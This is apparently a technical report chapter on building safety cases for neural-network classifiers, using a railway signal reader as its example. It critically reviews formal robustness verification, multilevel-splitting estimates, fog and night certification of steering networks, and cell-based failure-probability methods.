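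The proposer of the last benchmark also ran a test on whole test sets, which is a better guide for a safety case. He trained networks to resist small changes, then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255, one network labelled 83.5 per cent of the unaltered images correctly. The verifier proved that 66.0 per cent of all the images were both correctly labelled and robust, and it ran out of time on 6.6 per cent. The network labelled about another 11 per cent correctly, but some small change would make it mislabel them. The unfinished attempts alone would have taken more than a week if run one after another. A wider version of the network was more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but the verifier proved only 60.3 per cent and ran out of time on 14.3 per cent. With changes of up to 8/255, the proportion proved fell to about 35 per cent.

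These results are far from the signal reader's requirement of 2 failures in 10,000. The regions are also small. Dong and colleagues used a distance of 0.1 for the same photographs, about 13 times 2/255. They suggest that where a proof covers only part of a region, the assessor can use the proportion covered. But with 3,072 values per image, a proof at 2/255 covers about 10⁻³⁴⁰⁰ of a region at 0.1, so the assessor would have to treat almost all of that region as unproved.

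### Errors in the verifier

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it, and Zhao and colleagues wanted data on how often verification tools give incorrect results before anyone sets a prior confidence. VNN-COMP provides some of that data. In its regular benchmarks, the organisers recorded 1 incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 for Agate, which came last. They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months, largely with an AI coding tool.

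An assessor can't turn these counts directly into a probability that a proof is false. They include counterexamples that failed the organisers' checks, which waste time but don't make an unsafe network look safe. Agate's developer, for example, traced invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that wrote them out. The counts may also miss false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two of the benchmarks are therefore artificial. One has hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find, and the other consists of logic puzzles with known answers.

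Running a second tool helps less if it shares code with the first. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that settled 1,551 problems, uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could affect both. Rounding is another common source of error. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the computer on the train rounds every result, so their results can differ when the red and green scores are almost equal. One longer-term goal named by Ladner and colleagues is for tools to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check. An assessor would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the verifier.

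### Estimating the share of bad inputs

A counterexample from a verifier shows that a region is not robust, but not how many of the inputs in it the network gets wrong. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposes estimating the share of inputs that violate the property. Engineers first choose a probability distribution over the region, often a uniform one.

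If the constant in the small network were 0.5001 instead of 0.45, the output y would be negative whenever x is within 0.0001 of 0.5. These inputs make up one thousandth of the range from 0.4 to 0.6. A verifier would report a counterexample such as x = 0.5.

*Simple sampling* draws random values of x and measures the share that make y negative. To estimate this share with a standard error of a tenth of its value, the engineers need a sample size of about 100 divided by the share. That is 100,000 samples here, and a trillion for a share of 10⁻¹⁰.

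*Multilevel splitting* reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For the small network, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 values of x and keep the 100 with the lowest y. These lie within about 0.01 of 0.5.
2. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it out of the zone. Keep the 100 with the lowest y, which now lie within about 0.001 of 0.5.
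3. Copy and move them again. About a tenth now lie within 0.0001 of 0.5, where y is negative.

Each stage keeps a tenth of the samples, so the estimate after three stages is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Estimating a share of 10⁻²² would take 22 such stages, whereas simple sampling would need more than 10²² samples.

Webb and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of them had violations. Multilevel splitting found a violation for all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Simple sampling with ten billion samples took about three minutes per property and missed the eight rarest. They also ran multilevel splitting on an image network with about two million parameters, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes. The results agreed with simple sampling where violations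 were common enough to compare.

### Why the estimate is not a proof

If either kind of sampling finds a bad input, the region is unsafe, but the region may still contain bad inputs if sampling finds none. If simple sampling draws ten billion inputs and none are bad, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the share of bad inputs in the region is below 3 in 10 billion, which may be enough for a safety case.

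A clean result from multilevel splitting is harder to interpret. If the true share is zero, the method would never stop, so Webb and colleagues end it when the running estimate falls below a chosen cut-off and count the result as zero. In one experiment they set the cut-off at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

The running estimate can also fall below the cut-off when bad inputs are fairly common. Suppose the original safe network, where y is lowest at x = 0.5, also had a dip below zero at x = 0.43 that takes up one millionth of the range. If none of the first 10,000 samples lands in the dip, which is likely, the survivors gather around 0.5 and small steps can't take them to 0.43. The method then reports that the share of bad inputs is practically zero, although it is really one in a million. Repeating the run would probably give the same answer, so agreement between runs is not evidence that the method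 has found every bad region. Taking more and longer random steps reduces the problem, but the output alone doesn't show whether they were enough.

### What an estimate of 10⁻²² can mean

Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches on one image for each of four networks, two for handwritten digits (MNIST) and two for small photographs (CIFAR-10). One network in each pair had ordinary training, and the other had *adversarial training*, which uses images altered to mislead the network. They ran both the incomplete verifier AI2 and multilevel splitting on the same regions. They also used DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters a network's answer but does not always find it.

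| Network | Distance | Proof by AI2 | Estimated bad share | Smallest change DeepFool found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 0.3 | None | 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.315 |
| Digits, adversarial | 0.3 | None | 1.93 × 10⁻²² | 0.791 |
| Photographs, ordinary | 0.1 | None | 0.418 | 0.019 |
| Photographs, adversarial | 0.1 | None | 1.92 × 10⁻²² | 0.215 |

AI2 gave the same answer in all four cases, but the estimates put the network's error rate at about 42 per cent in one region and close to zero in the other three. No verifier could have proved the region in the third row robust, because DeepFool's altered image lies well inside it. The first region probably can't be proved robust either, since an estimate above the cut-off normally means that the sampler reached misclassified images.

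The other two regions may contain no bad images. Both estimates are almost exactly e⁻⁵⁰, which is 1.93 × 10⁻²². Two unrelated networks are unlikely to have the same bad share by chance, so these values look like the sampler's cut-off. If so, the table should list "no bad image found, and estimated share below 2 × 10⁻²²". The digit network has a single hidden layer of 256 units, so a current complete verifier might be able to determine whether its region contains any bad images.

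Even if an estimate of 10⁻²² for the share of bad images is correct, those images could extend almost as far as the region does in every direction. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a box that is 93.8 per cent as wide as the region in every pixel has only about 2 × 10⁻²² of its volume.

The estimate also assumes that every point in the region is equally likely, which amounts to adding independent random noise to each pixel. A train's camera produces some such noise, but fog, rain and low sun change many pixels together. The images that fog can produce have practically no volume in pixel space, so the network could misread all of them without affecting the estimate. The estimate is even less relevant when an attacker searches for images that the network misreads.

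For a safety case, the difference between 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻²² does not matter in practice. The signal reader may fail on 2 images in 10,000, and the chance that someone mislabelled the central image, or that the sampling program has a bug, is far greater than either number. If the noise model is suitable, an assessor can treat the region's contribution to the failure probability as negligible and include the remaining doubts in the prior confidence.

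### Choosing which changes to cover

Both proofs and estimates apply only to the set of images that the engineers chose. A good set includes the variations that occur in service, excludes images that no camera would take, and contains only images with the same true label. Defining the set by limiting how much each pixel can change simplifies the mathematics, but meets the first two conditions poorly. To include a night-time version of a daytime photograph, the set would have to allow large changes to almost every pixel, so it would also include images that look like static and images of other signals.

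Some VNN-COMP benchmarks use more realistic sets. One is based on a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room and is used to check whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly, for instance a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. A train at 125 km/h moves about 140,000 times as far between two images. Another benchmark puts a second neural network in front of a digit classifier to produce slanted versions of each digit. A proof then covers every slant that the second network can produce, but no others.

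Alternatively, engineers can describe a change with a single number, such as the strength of fog. Verification is then easy, because there is only one parameter to search however many pixels change. The engineers still have to justify that the true label holds at every strength in the set. If the thickest fog hides the lamp, the image no longer shows whether the signal is red or green, so the set has to stop at a strength where a person could still read the signal.

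### A steering network in fog, darkness and low sun

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied this idea to networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. They used CARLA, an open driving simulator, with one highway and one arterial road (a main road through a city). The car drove at a constant 32 km/h, and the network controlled only the steering. For each road, they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. They kept the networks small enough to verify, at about 5,000 to 102,000 ReLUs, by training them to copy larger ones.

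At each of many positions along the road, the simulator produced a clear image and a disturbed image from exactly the same viewpoint. Ghalan and colleagues then defined every strength in between by blending the two:

x(s) = clear image + s × (disturbed image − clear image)

Here, s runs from 0 for the clear image to 1 for the full disturbance. They had earlier tried a standard fog formula instead of the simulator's images. The formula reproduced the simulated fog fairly well, but they abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's version. They also left out rain, because the simulator draws it with random variation that two images can't capture.

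Next they needed to know how large a steering error the car could tolerate. The car had 0.668 metres of room on each side. A constant steering error Δδ (in radians) that lasts for T seconds moves a car with speed v and wheelbase L sideways by about

v²T²Δδ / 2L

With T = 1.85 seconds, the largest tolerable steering error is 0.84 degrees. At each position, CROWN bounded how far the disturbance could move the steering from the network's output on the clear image. The range of disturbance strengths was split into 16 pieces to tighten the bounds. With only four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the tolerance. A network was certified if its deviation, averaged over the whole lap, could not exceed 0.84 degrees in either direction. An earlier criterion, based on the single worst image, had rejected networks that drove well.

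They also drove three laps in each condition at full strength. A network passed if the car never left its lane.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear training | Passed, certified | Failed, refused | Failed, refused |
| Highway, mixed training | Passed, certified | Passed, certified | Passed, certified |
| Arterial, clear training | Failed, refused | Failed, refused | Failed, refused |
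| Arterial, mixed training | Passed, refused | Passed, refused | Passed, certified |

The verdicts match in 10 of the 12 cases, six of six on the highway and four of six on the arterial road. The highway result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the value of T from the laps on which cars began to leave that road. They then used the same value on the arterial road. However, the highway verdicts stay the same over a fairly wide range of T.

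#### Two refusals for networks that drove cleanly

In the two mismatches, the arterial network with mixed training stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but the verifier did not certify it. Ghalan and colleagues found actual combinations of strengths for which the average error reached 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night, so loose bounds do not explain the failed certifications.

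Those combinations are unrealistic, however. The certificate covers more cases than the road test because it allows a different fog strength at each of the 133 positions on the arterial road, so the fog can be thick at one position, absent at the next and thick again after that. A driven lap has one fog strength throughout, and the researchers found no single strength that took either network outside the tolerance.

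They could verify a narrower property with little extra computation, because the verifier has already bounded the steering for each of the 16 strength intervals at each position. For each interval, they could average the bounds over all positions, then take the worst of the 16 results. This would cover every lap with a constant strength and might be enough to certify both networks. For fog banks, engineers could allow the strength to vary gradually along the road.

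#### Worst cases at intermediate strengths

In full-strength fog, the arterial network with clear training had an average steering error of only 0.69 of the tolerance, and in full low sun only 0.37. A check at full strength alone would have certified it in both conditions. Its largest errors occurred at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at s = 0.41 in fog and 1.87 times at s = 0.60 in low sun. The car left its lane in every lap in both conditions, and Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the verifier found a failure between the test cases.

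The laps do not support that conclusion, because the researchers drove them only at full strength, where the calculated error was within the tolerance. The calculation therefore failed to predict what happened at full strength, and nobody has yet checked its predictions for intermediate strengths. Similarly, the highway network with clear training left its lane in low sun, although its average error stayed within the tolerance at every strength.

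Averaging over the whole lap may be part of the reason. If the car steers too far left for several hundred metres and too far right for several hundred more, the two errors cancel in the average, but either could take it out of its lane. An error needs to last only 1.85 seconds, or about 17 metres, to use up the car's room within the lane. An average over a similar distance would reflect this danger better, although it might also reject more networks that drive cleanly.

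#### What the certificates leave out

The certificates limit only the error that the disturbance adds. They measure that error against the network's steering on the clear image, whether or not that steering is right, so they show robustness rather than astuteness. On the arterial road, the network with mixed training already drifted up to 0.40 metres from the centre of its lane in clear conditions. In low sun, the only condition in which it was certified there, it drifted 0.67 metres and used nearly all the available room. At night, without a certificate, it drifted only 0.30 metres.

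The verified positions are also about 14 metres apart, and the certificates do not cover the images in between. A blend may differ from a real intermediate condition. For example, the midpoint between a daylight image and a night image with headlights is not the same as dusk. A good result for one network may not carry over to another. When the researchers trained 16 more networks with mixed conditions for the arterial road and tested them against a stricter standard, none passed.

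The signal reader would be easier to certify in some respects because it classifies one image of each signal, so the engineers need no model of how errors build up along the track. They could produce a clear and a foggy image of every signal on the line from the set distance, label each with the true colour, and use the verifier to check whether that colour still scores highest at every fog strength. They would still have to show that the network reacts to simulated fog as it does to real fog. Showing that the images are similar may not be enough, since the fog formula that Ghalan and colleagues rejected produced images close to the simulator's but had a very different effect on the steering.

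## Combining robustness results into a failure probability

A verifier or a sampler examines one small region of inputs at a time. To combine these results into a failure probability for the whole network, engineers have to weight each region's result by how often its inputs occur in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). Dong and colleagues later extended it to camera images and based a safety argument on it.

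The engineers divide the set of all possible inputs into small cells, and then

pfd = Σᵢ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network misclassifies. The formula only groups the inputs in the definition of pfd by cell, so it is exact however the engineers draw the cells. Opᵢ and λᵢ are difficult to estimate.

### Four steps and three cells

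In this method, the engineers choose the cells, estimate each cell's profile weight, estimate the misclassified share in each cell, and combine the results into an estimate of pfd with an upper bound. In the invented example below, all of the signal reader's inputs fall in three cells. The numbers after ± are standard errors.

| Cell | Profile weight | Misclassified share | Contribution to pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
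| A, clear view | 0.90 ± 0.010 | 0.001 ± 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
| B, rain | 0.09 ± 0.010 | 0.010 ± 0.002 | 0.0009 |
| C, glare | 0.01 ± 0.004 | 0.200 ± 0.050 | 0.0020 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0038 |

More than half of the failures come from glare, although only 1 image in 100 has it. To find out how uncertain the total is, the method adds up the uncertainty from every cell:

V[pfd] = Σᵢ (λᵢ² V[Opᵢ] + Opᵢ² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[Opᵢ])

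V stands for variance, which is the square of the standard error. For cell C the sum is

0.2² × 0.004² + 0.01² × 0.05² + 0.05² × 0.004² = 9.3 × 10⁻⁷

All three cells together give 1.18 × 10⁻⁶, and the square root of that is a standard error of 0.0011. If the total roughly follows a normal distribution, the assessor can be 97.5 per cent confident that pfd is at most

0.0038 + 1.96 × 0.0011 ≈ 0.0059

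Cell C accounts for about 79 per cent of the variance, mostly because the engineers are unsure how often glare occurs. If they collect enough data to halve the standard error of C's weight, the bound falls to 0.0054. Halving the standard error of A's misclassified share lowers it only to 0.0058, although 90 per cent of all images fall in A.

### Cells small enough to have one true label

To count the misclassified inputs in a cell, the engineers need to know the true label of every input in it. The method therefore requires cells small enough that the true label cannot change within them. It relies on *r-separation*, the property that any two inputs with different true labels are at least 2r apart. Two inputs within a distance d of the same central image are at most 2d apart, so if d is smaller than r, they must have the same true label.

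Dong and colleagues take this property from Yang and colleagues (2020), who observed it in collections of real images. In those collections, r was typically three to seven times the distance that robustness studies use. Dong and colleagues set their distances much closer to the limit. They estimated r as 0.369 for MNIST and used 0.3, and for CIFAR-10 they estimated 0.106 and used 0.1.

Dong and colleagues estimate r from the closest pair of inputs with different labels in their data. More data can lower this estimate but never raise it, because a new pair may be closer than all the earlier ones. Their two synthetic sets of points in a square fit this pattern, with an estimate of 0.0044 for the sparse set and 0.0020 for the dense one. In their running example, the Siemens contest, each input is also a point in a square. If red points meet green points along a line, some red and green points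 are arbitrarily close together, so the true r is zero and the estimate of 0.004 reflects only the spacing of the sampled points.

Images of signals may be better separated, because a lit red lamp and a lit green lamp differ strongly in a few pixels. But the separation shrinks when the signal is hard to read. If the two lamps differ by 0.8 in their most different pixel on a clear day, r is at most 0.4. Fog that lets through 5 per cent of the contrast reduces the difference to 0.04 and the limit on r to 0.02. A cell that extends 0.1 from the image of a foggy red signal would then also contain the image of the same signal showing green. Dong and colleagues recommend recalculating r as labelled data arrive in service, and drawing new cells if r has changed a lot.

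### Empty cells and the network's own vote

When a cell contains labelled inputs from the engineers' data, those labels determine the cell's true label. If the labels differ, Dong and colleagues conservatively count every input in the cell as misclassified.

Most cells contain no data. For each of these "empty" cells, the method runs the network on random inputs from the cell and takes the most frequent output as the true label. If the network classifies 80 per cent of the inputs as green and 20 per cent as red, the method records a misclassified share of 20 per cent.

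This procedure can only err in the network's favour, because the most frequent answer is the label that minimises the misclassified share. If the signal in that cell is actually red, the true share is 80 per cent, not 20. If the network answers green every time and the signal is red, the method records a share of zero when the true share is 100 per cent. If cell C in the example were empty, with the same 20 per cent minority, and the vote there were wrong, the true pfd would be 0.0098 instead of 0.0038.

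The vote relies on the assumption that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. With two labels, this makes the majority answer correct, but it also rules out cells in which the network is wrong most of the time, and a safety case must establish whether such cells exist. With more than two labels, the assumption does not guarantee that the vote is correct. A digit classifier that is right on 15 per cent of the inputs in a cell beats random guessing among ten digits, yet it may wrongly label 60 per cent of them "7", and the vote would then pick the wrong label.

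Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong if the network performs very badly in some regions, and suggest detecting such regions or paying people to label more cells. Human labelling works, but a strict bound requires many labels. Suppose the engineers draw 500 empty cells at random according to their profile weights, and human labellers find the network's majority answer correct in all of them. The engineers can then be 95 per cent confident that wrongly labelled cells make up less than 0.6 per cent of use. To lower that bound to the 2 in 10,000 required of the signal reader, they would need to label about 15,000 cells. An operational test of the same size would give the same bound directly.

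Alternatively, an assessor could treat every input in an empty cell as misclassified, but for images this again gives a bound close to 1.

### Sampling cells for images

The Siemens points need only 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, which a computer can evaluate in about 40 minutes. Covering the pixel space of MNIST would take at least 10¹⁷⁴ cells. For images, Dong and colleagues therefore evaluate only neighbourhoods around the images they have. They compress each image into a short code, estimate how common such codes are, and rebuild an image from the code. They then make small random changes to the rebuilt image and use multilevel splitting to estimate what share of the changed images is misclassified.

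They then select k of these neighbourhoods at random and take a weighted average:

pfd ≈ Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the estimated density at the image's code. The variance formula for this version is

V[pfd] = (Σ wᵢλᵢ² / Σ wᵢ − pfd²) / (k − 1)

It is large when the misclassified share differs a lot between neighbourhoods, and it falls as the engineers evaluate more of them. Evaluating one neighbourhood took 0.43 seconds for MNIST and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10. At these rates, evaluating 70,000 digits would take over eight hours, and evaluating 25,000 photographs would take almost two days.

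This weighting has a flaw that Dong and colleagues do not discuss. They assume that the images already follow the operational profile, so common kinds of image already appear more often in the collection. Giving those images a larger weight as well counts their frequency twice. Take the early signal reader, which misreads 0.1 per cent of day images and 2 per cent of night images. With 10 per cent of running at night, its pfd is 0.29 per cent. A collection that follows the profile has nine day images for every night image, and a plain average over it gives the correct 0.29 per cent. If day codes are also nine times as dense as night codes, the weighted average is

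(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0012

which is less than half the true value. The error is usually in this direction, because networks tend to do worst on rare inputs. The correct weight for an image is its density in service divided by its density in the collection, as in importance sampling. If the two densities are equal, every image should have the same weight.

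The variance formula has a related problem because it divides by k − 1, which treats all k neighbourhoods as equally informative. If 10 neighbourhoods out of 1,000 carry 99 per cent of the weight, the estimate is about as precise as one from 10 equally weighted neighbourhoods, and the formula gives a standard error about ten times too small.

### Turning assumptions into side-claims

The 2021 paper stated six assumptions, and Dong and colleagues added a seventh for the sampled version. They also wrote an argument template in CAE notation that brings these assumptions into the safety case. Its top claim is that the network's object detection is safe enough. Like the 2020 framework, the template lists safety-related properties but develops only reliability, and within reliability only classification. The classification claim is that pfd is below p_req, with a stated confidence.

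In this template, a demand is the first image in which an object is large enough to count as visible. Excluding later images of the same object makes the demands closer to independent.

The argument for the classification claim follows the four steps of the method. Each step becomes a claim, and each assumption becomes a *side-claim*, which the argument depends on and which needs its own justification. The table lists them in plain words.

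| Step and claim | Side-claims that need justification |
|---|---|
| Choosing cells: the division suits the problem | 1. Inputs with different labels are r-separated, and the data are good enough to estimate r |
| Estimating weights: they reflect real use | 2. The data are a sample from the operational profile |
| Evaluating cells: the misclassified shares are right | 3. Every input in a cell smaller than r has the same true label |
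| | 4. The network does better than random guessing in every cell |
| | 5. All inputs in a cell are equally likely |
| Combining: the estimate and bound follow | 6. Errors in the estimated weights and shares are independent |
| | 7. For images, the choice of neighbourhoods is the main source of uncertainty |

Sampling adds two weaknesses that the safety case has to address. The collection of neighbourhoods may be biased, and the engineers evaluate only a small fraction of the possible ones. Dong and colleagues propose checking the collection for bias and rebuilding it if necessary, and they rely on the variance formula for the second weakness.

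A side-claim gives a reviewer something specific to question. For the signal reader, an engineer could support side-claim 2 with timetables and weather records, and side-claim 5 with measurements of the camera's noise. Side-claim 4 needs labels from people, because the network's own answers are not evidence that it is right.

The results cast doubt on side-claim 7. Dong and colleagues consider this claim reasonable when the density and robustness estimates are fairly reliable and k is much smaller than the number of neighbourhoods available. Their MNIST estimates use k = 70,000, the number of images in the whole collection. The formula leaves out errors in the weights, which at this k matter much more than sampling error.

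Side-claim 6 simplifies the mathematics, but Dong and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify. The weights have to add up to 1, so if one is too high, others must be too low. Neighbouring cells also get their weights from the same data points, so their errors are usually similar.

Counting failures in an operational test requires only side-claim 2, correct labels for the test inputs and reasonably independent tests. It doesn't require r-separation or a vote, so the failure count is a good standard for checking the method Dong and colleagues propose. They, however, doubt that any other method for assessing machine-learning reliability achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions.

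### Estimates compared with test error

If the test data follow the operational profile, the share of test inputs a network gets wrong is an unbiased estimate of pfd. The cell method estimates the same quantity from the same kind of data, so the two estimates should agree within sampling error. The table compares them for the seven classifiers where Dong and colleagues report both.

| Data and training | Test error | Estimated pfd | Test error divided by estimate |
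|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 0.0180 | 0.0049 | 3.7 |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 0.0800 | 0.0083 | 9.7 |
| Synthetic points, dense | 0.0079 | 0.0052 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.0235 | 0.00047 | 50 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.0212 | 0.00018 | 120 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0854 | 0.315 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.1628 | 0.097 | 1.7 |

Six of the seven estimates are below the test error, one of them by a factor of 120, and the seventh is almost four times the test error. Chance does not explain differences this large, because a measured error of 0.0235 on 10,000 test digits has a standard error of 0.0015.

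When the cell estimate and the test error disagree, at least one of the assumptions must be wrong, or the test data do not follow the profile. Dong and colleagues instead interpret the differences as extra information. They describe the method as enlarging the test set with new cases around each original input, and summarise reliability as generalisability multiplied by robustness. On this view, a network with a low test error can still be unreliable because small changes to its inputs mislead it. But pfd depends only on inputs that occur in use. If the camera on a train adds noise to its images, test images from that camera contain the same noise, and the test error already includes its effect.

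#### Points in a square

For the three sets of points, the vote in empty cells is a likely cause. Suppose that every point in the square is equally likely, that the true label changes from red to green at a horizontal position of 0.50, and that the classifier changes its answer at 0.52. It misclassifies every point in the strip between these positions, so pfd is 0.02. The strip contains 1,250 cells, each 0.004 wide. The classifier gives the same answer throughout each cell, so if all of them are empty, the vote detects no errors and the estimated pfd is zero. If 100 of them contain a correctly labelled point, the method counts those 100 cells as wrong and the estimate becomes 100 / 62,500 = 0.0016.

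Labelled points from the training data are even less informative, because training corrects the classifier's errors at those points. In the Siemens example, the classifier was wrong on 0.05 per cent of its training data and 1.8 per cent of the test data. It was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, rather than a neural network.

In an empty cell, the method can count errors only if the classifier's answer changes within the cell. A straight vertical boundary through the square crosses 250 cells and adds about 0.001 to the estimate on average, whether or not the boundary is correctly placed. With cells half as wide, the same boundary would add about 0.0005, so part of the estimate depends on cell size.

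The results fit this explanation. The test error is almost ten times the estimate for the sparse points, where more cells are empty, but only 1.5 times the estimate for the dense points. Dong and colleagues also attribute the better agreement to the richer data.

The profile weights had a smaller effect here. They raise the estimate for the Siemens points from 0.0030, the value with equal weights for all cells, to 0.0049, because the classifier makes most of its errors near the middle of the square, where the data are densest. The weighting is meant to do this, and it does not count frequency twice because each cell in a complete set of equal cells has one weight.

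#### Digits

For the MNIST network with ordinary training, most of the gap comes from the weights. Dong and colleagues also calculated an average with equal weights, which they interpret as the result for a flat profile, and it settled above the test error of 0.0235. The weighted estimate was 0.00047, so the weights alone reduced the result at least fiftyfold. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the digits have a very uneven operational profile. Counting frequency twice would also cause such a reduction, since unusual digits have a low density and are also the ones the network is most likely to misread.

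Two other features of the method may make the network look more reliable than it is. The decoder can rebuild a badly written 7 as a cleaner, more typical one. The number of neighbourhoods, 70,000, also matches the size of the full MNIST collection, which suggests that most of them come from its 60,000 training images, of which the network misread only 0.5 per cent.

The estimate is sensitive to how engineers choose and weight the neighbourhoods. Zhao, Huang and colleagues earlier used only the k highest-ranked cells and obtained 0.0365 for MNIST, which is above the test error and about 77 times the later estimate. For CIFAR-10 they obtained 0.234, compared with 0.315 later. A railway with a p_req of 0.001 would accept a digit classifier based on the later MNIST estimate but reject it based on the earlier one.

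#### Photographs

For the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the estimate is much higher than the test error. The weights do not explain the gap, because the codes are more evenly spread here and the estimates with and without weights are close. The gap probably comes from the method's random changes to every pixel, which can be as large as 0.1, or about 25 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. In one neighbourhood, this noise made the network misclassify 42 per cent of the images. The test photographs have no added noise. Rebuilding the photographs from codes of only 16 numbers may also have blurred them enough to cause errors.

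This affects which network the engineers would choose. Ordinary training gives the lower test error, with 8.5 per cent of photographs wrong compared with 16.3 per cent after adversarial training, but adversarial training gives the lower estimated pfd, at 9.7 per cent compared with 31.5 per cent. If the camera in service adds that much independent noise to every pixel, the test photographs were unrepresentative and the engineers should prefer adversarial training. Otherwise, adversarial training would nearly double the failure rate. The engineers could decide better by measuring the camera's noise than by relying on either set of figures.

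### The printed upper bounds

For the three sets of points, Dong and colleagues also report a variance and a 97.5 per cent upper bound. The formula for the bound adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, but the printed bounds equal the estimate plus 1.96 times the figure in the variance column. The bounds therefore do not match the formula if that column contains variances.

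| Points | Estimate | Figure in the variance column | Printed bound | Bound if that figure is a variance | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 0.004891 | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 | 0.0180 |
| Sparse | 0.008290 | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | 0.0156 | 0.0800 |
| Dense | 0.005249 | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | 0.0080 | 0.0079 |

Either the column contains standard errors under the wrong heading, or someone left out the square root when calculating the bounds. The 2021 paper has the same formula and bounds, so comparing the two versions does not show which explanation is correct.

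The size of the figures does help. The Siemens density estimate places a normal curve of width 0.2 on every data point. Even if all the points lay exactly at the centre of one cell, the density there would be 1 / (2π × 0.2²), or about 4. A cell has an area of 0.000016, so no cell can have a weight above 0.000064. From this limit and the estimated pfd of 0.0049, it follows that each of the three terms in the variance formula adds up to at most

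0.000064 × 0.0049 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷

even if the engineers had almost no data. The variance therefore cannot exceed about 10⁻⁶, but the column gives 4 × 10⁻⁶. As a standard error, 0.000004 is quite possible. The column is most likely mislabelled, and the printed bounds then do follow from the formula.

They are still far too narrow. A bound of 0.004899 on an estimate of 0.004891 allows for an error of less than 0.2 per cent. This precision comes from assuming that errors in different cells are independent, because independent errors mostly cancel out. In the Siemens example, the misclassified inputs add up to the equivalent of about 186 full cells. If the weight of each cell were off by 5 per cent, independently of the others, the total would be off by only about 0.4 per cent, but if every weight were 5 per cent too low, the total would be 5 per cent too low as well. The normal curves are 50 cells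 wide, so the weights of neighbouring cells will mostly be wrong in the same direction.

The larger errors exceed both versions of the bound. The test error is more than twice the wider bound of 0.0088 for the Siemens points and about five times that bound for the sparse points. An upper bound that covers only sampling error can be very precise and still fall below the true value.

### Vehicles and a hospital tool

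Dong and colleagues also applied the method to object detectors on two vehicles. They measured the detectors' accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1, averaged over object types, that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections.

The detector for the simulated underwater vehicle recognises six types of object. Adversarial training lowered its mAP on test images from 0.92 to 0.85, but the estimated pfd improved because, as with CIFAR-10, the estimate depends on resistance to pixel noise. The loss of precision was uneven across object types. Average precision fell by only 0.03 for gas canisters but from 0.91 to 0.71 for the docking cage, and safe docking is one of the mission's requirements. To estimate r, Dong and colleagues removed every image that showed more than one labelled object, because such an image has no single true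 label. The vehicle would still encounter those scenes in service, so the safety case would need separate evidence for them.

The ground vehicle was a real robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training cut its test mAP from 0.99 to 0.80 and its average precision for the one-way sign from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues conclude from their estimates that adversarial training can make a network less reliable if it lowers accuracy too much. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a more robust network is safer.

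They made a more direct check on CORONET, a tool that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Its model is a decision tree with 11 inputs and three possible outputs. The estimated failure probability rose as they allowed larger disturbances to the inputs, and agreed with an estimate from 100,000 simple random samples. For very small disturbances, failures are rare and were much easier to find with the cell method than with simple random sampling. This is good evidence that the sampling works with 11 inputs. The check did not test the profile weights for images or the vote in empty cells, or compare the estimate with patient outcomes.

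### When neighbourhoods add to a test

Robustness results can still improve on a plain test count, depending on how a network's errors are distributed. Suppose that pfd is 1 per cent. If the network misclassifies 1 per cent of the inputs in every neighbourhood, thoroughly evaluating one neighbourhood is enough to find pfd. But if it misclassifies every input in 1 per cent of the neighbourhoods and none in the rest, evaluating a neighbourhood gives no more information than testing its central image. Networks that resist pixel noise are probably closer to the second case, so the extra computation adds little information for them.

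Neighbourhoods are most useful for finding near misses. Say the engineers test the signal reader on 10,000 images from service and it reads all of them correctly. They then add noise like that of the actual camera and find 20 images for which the network misreads 10 per cent of the noisy versions. The average misclassified share is

20 × 0.1 / 10,000 = 0.0002

This equals the entire p_req, although the test count was zero. The result is meaningful only if the engineers start from real images instead of reconstructed ones, get the labels from people, and weight every image equally if the sample already follows the profile.

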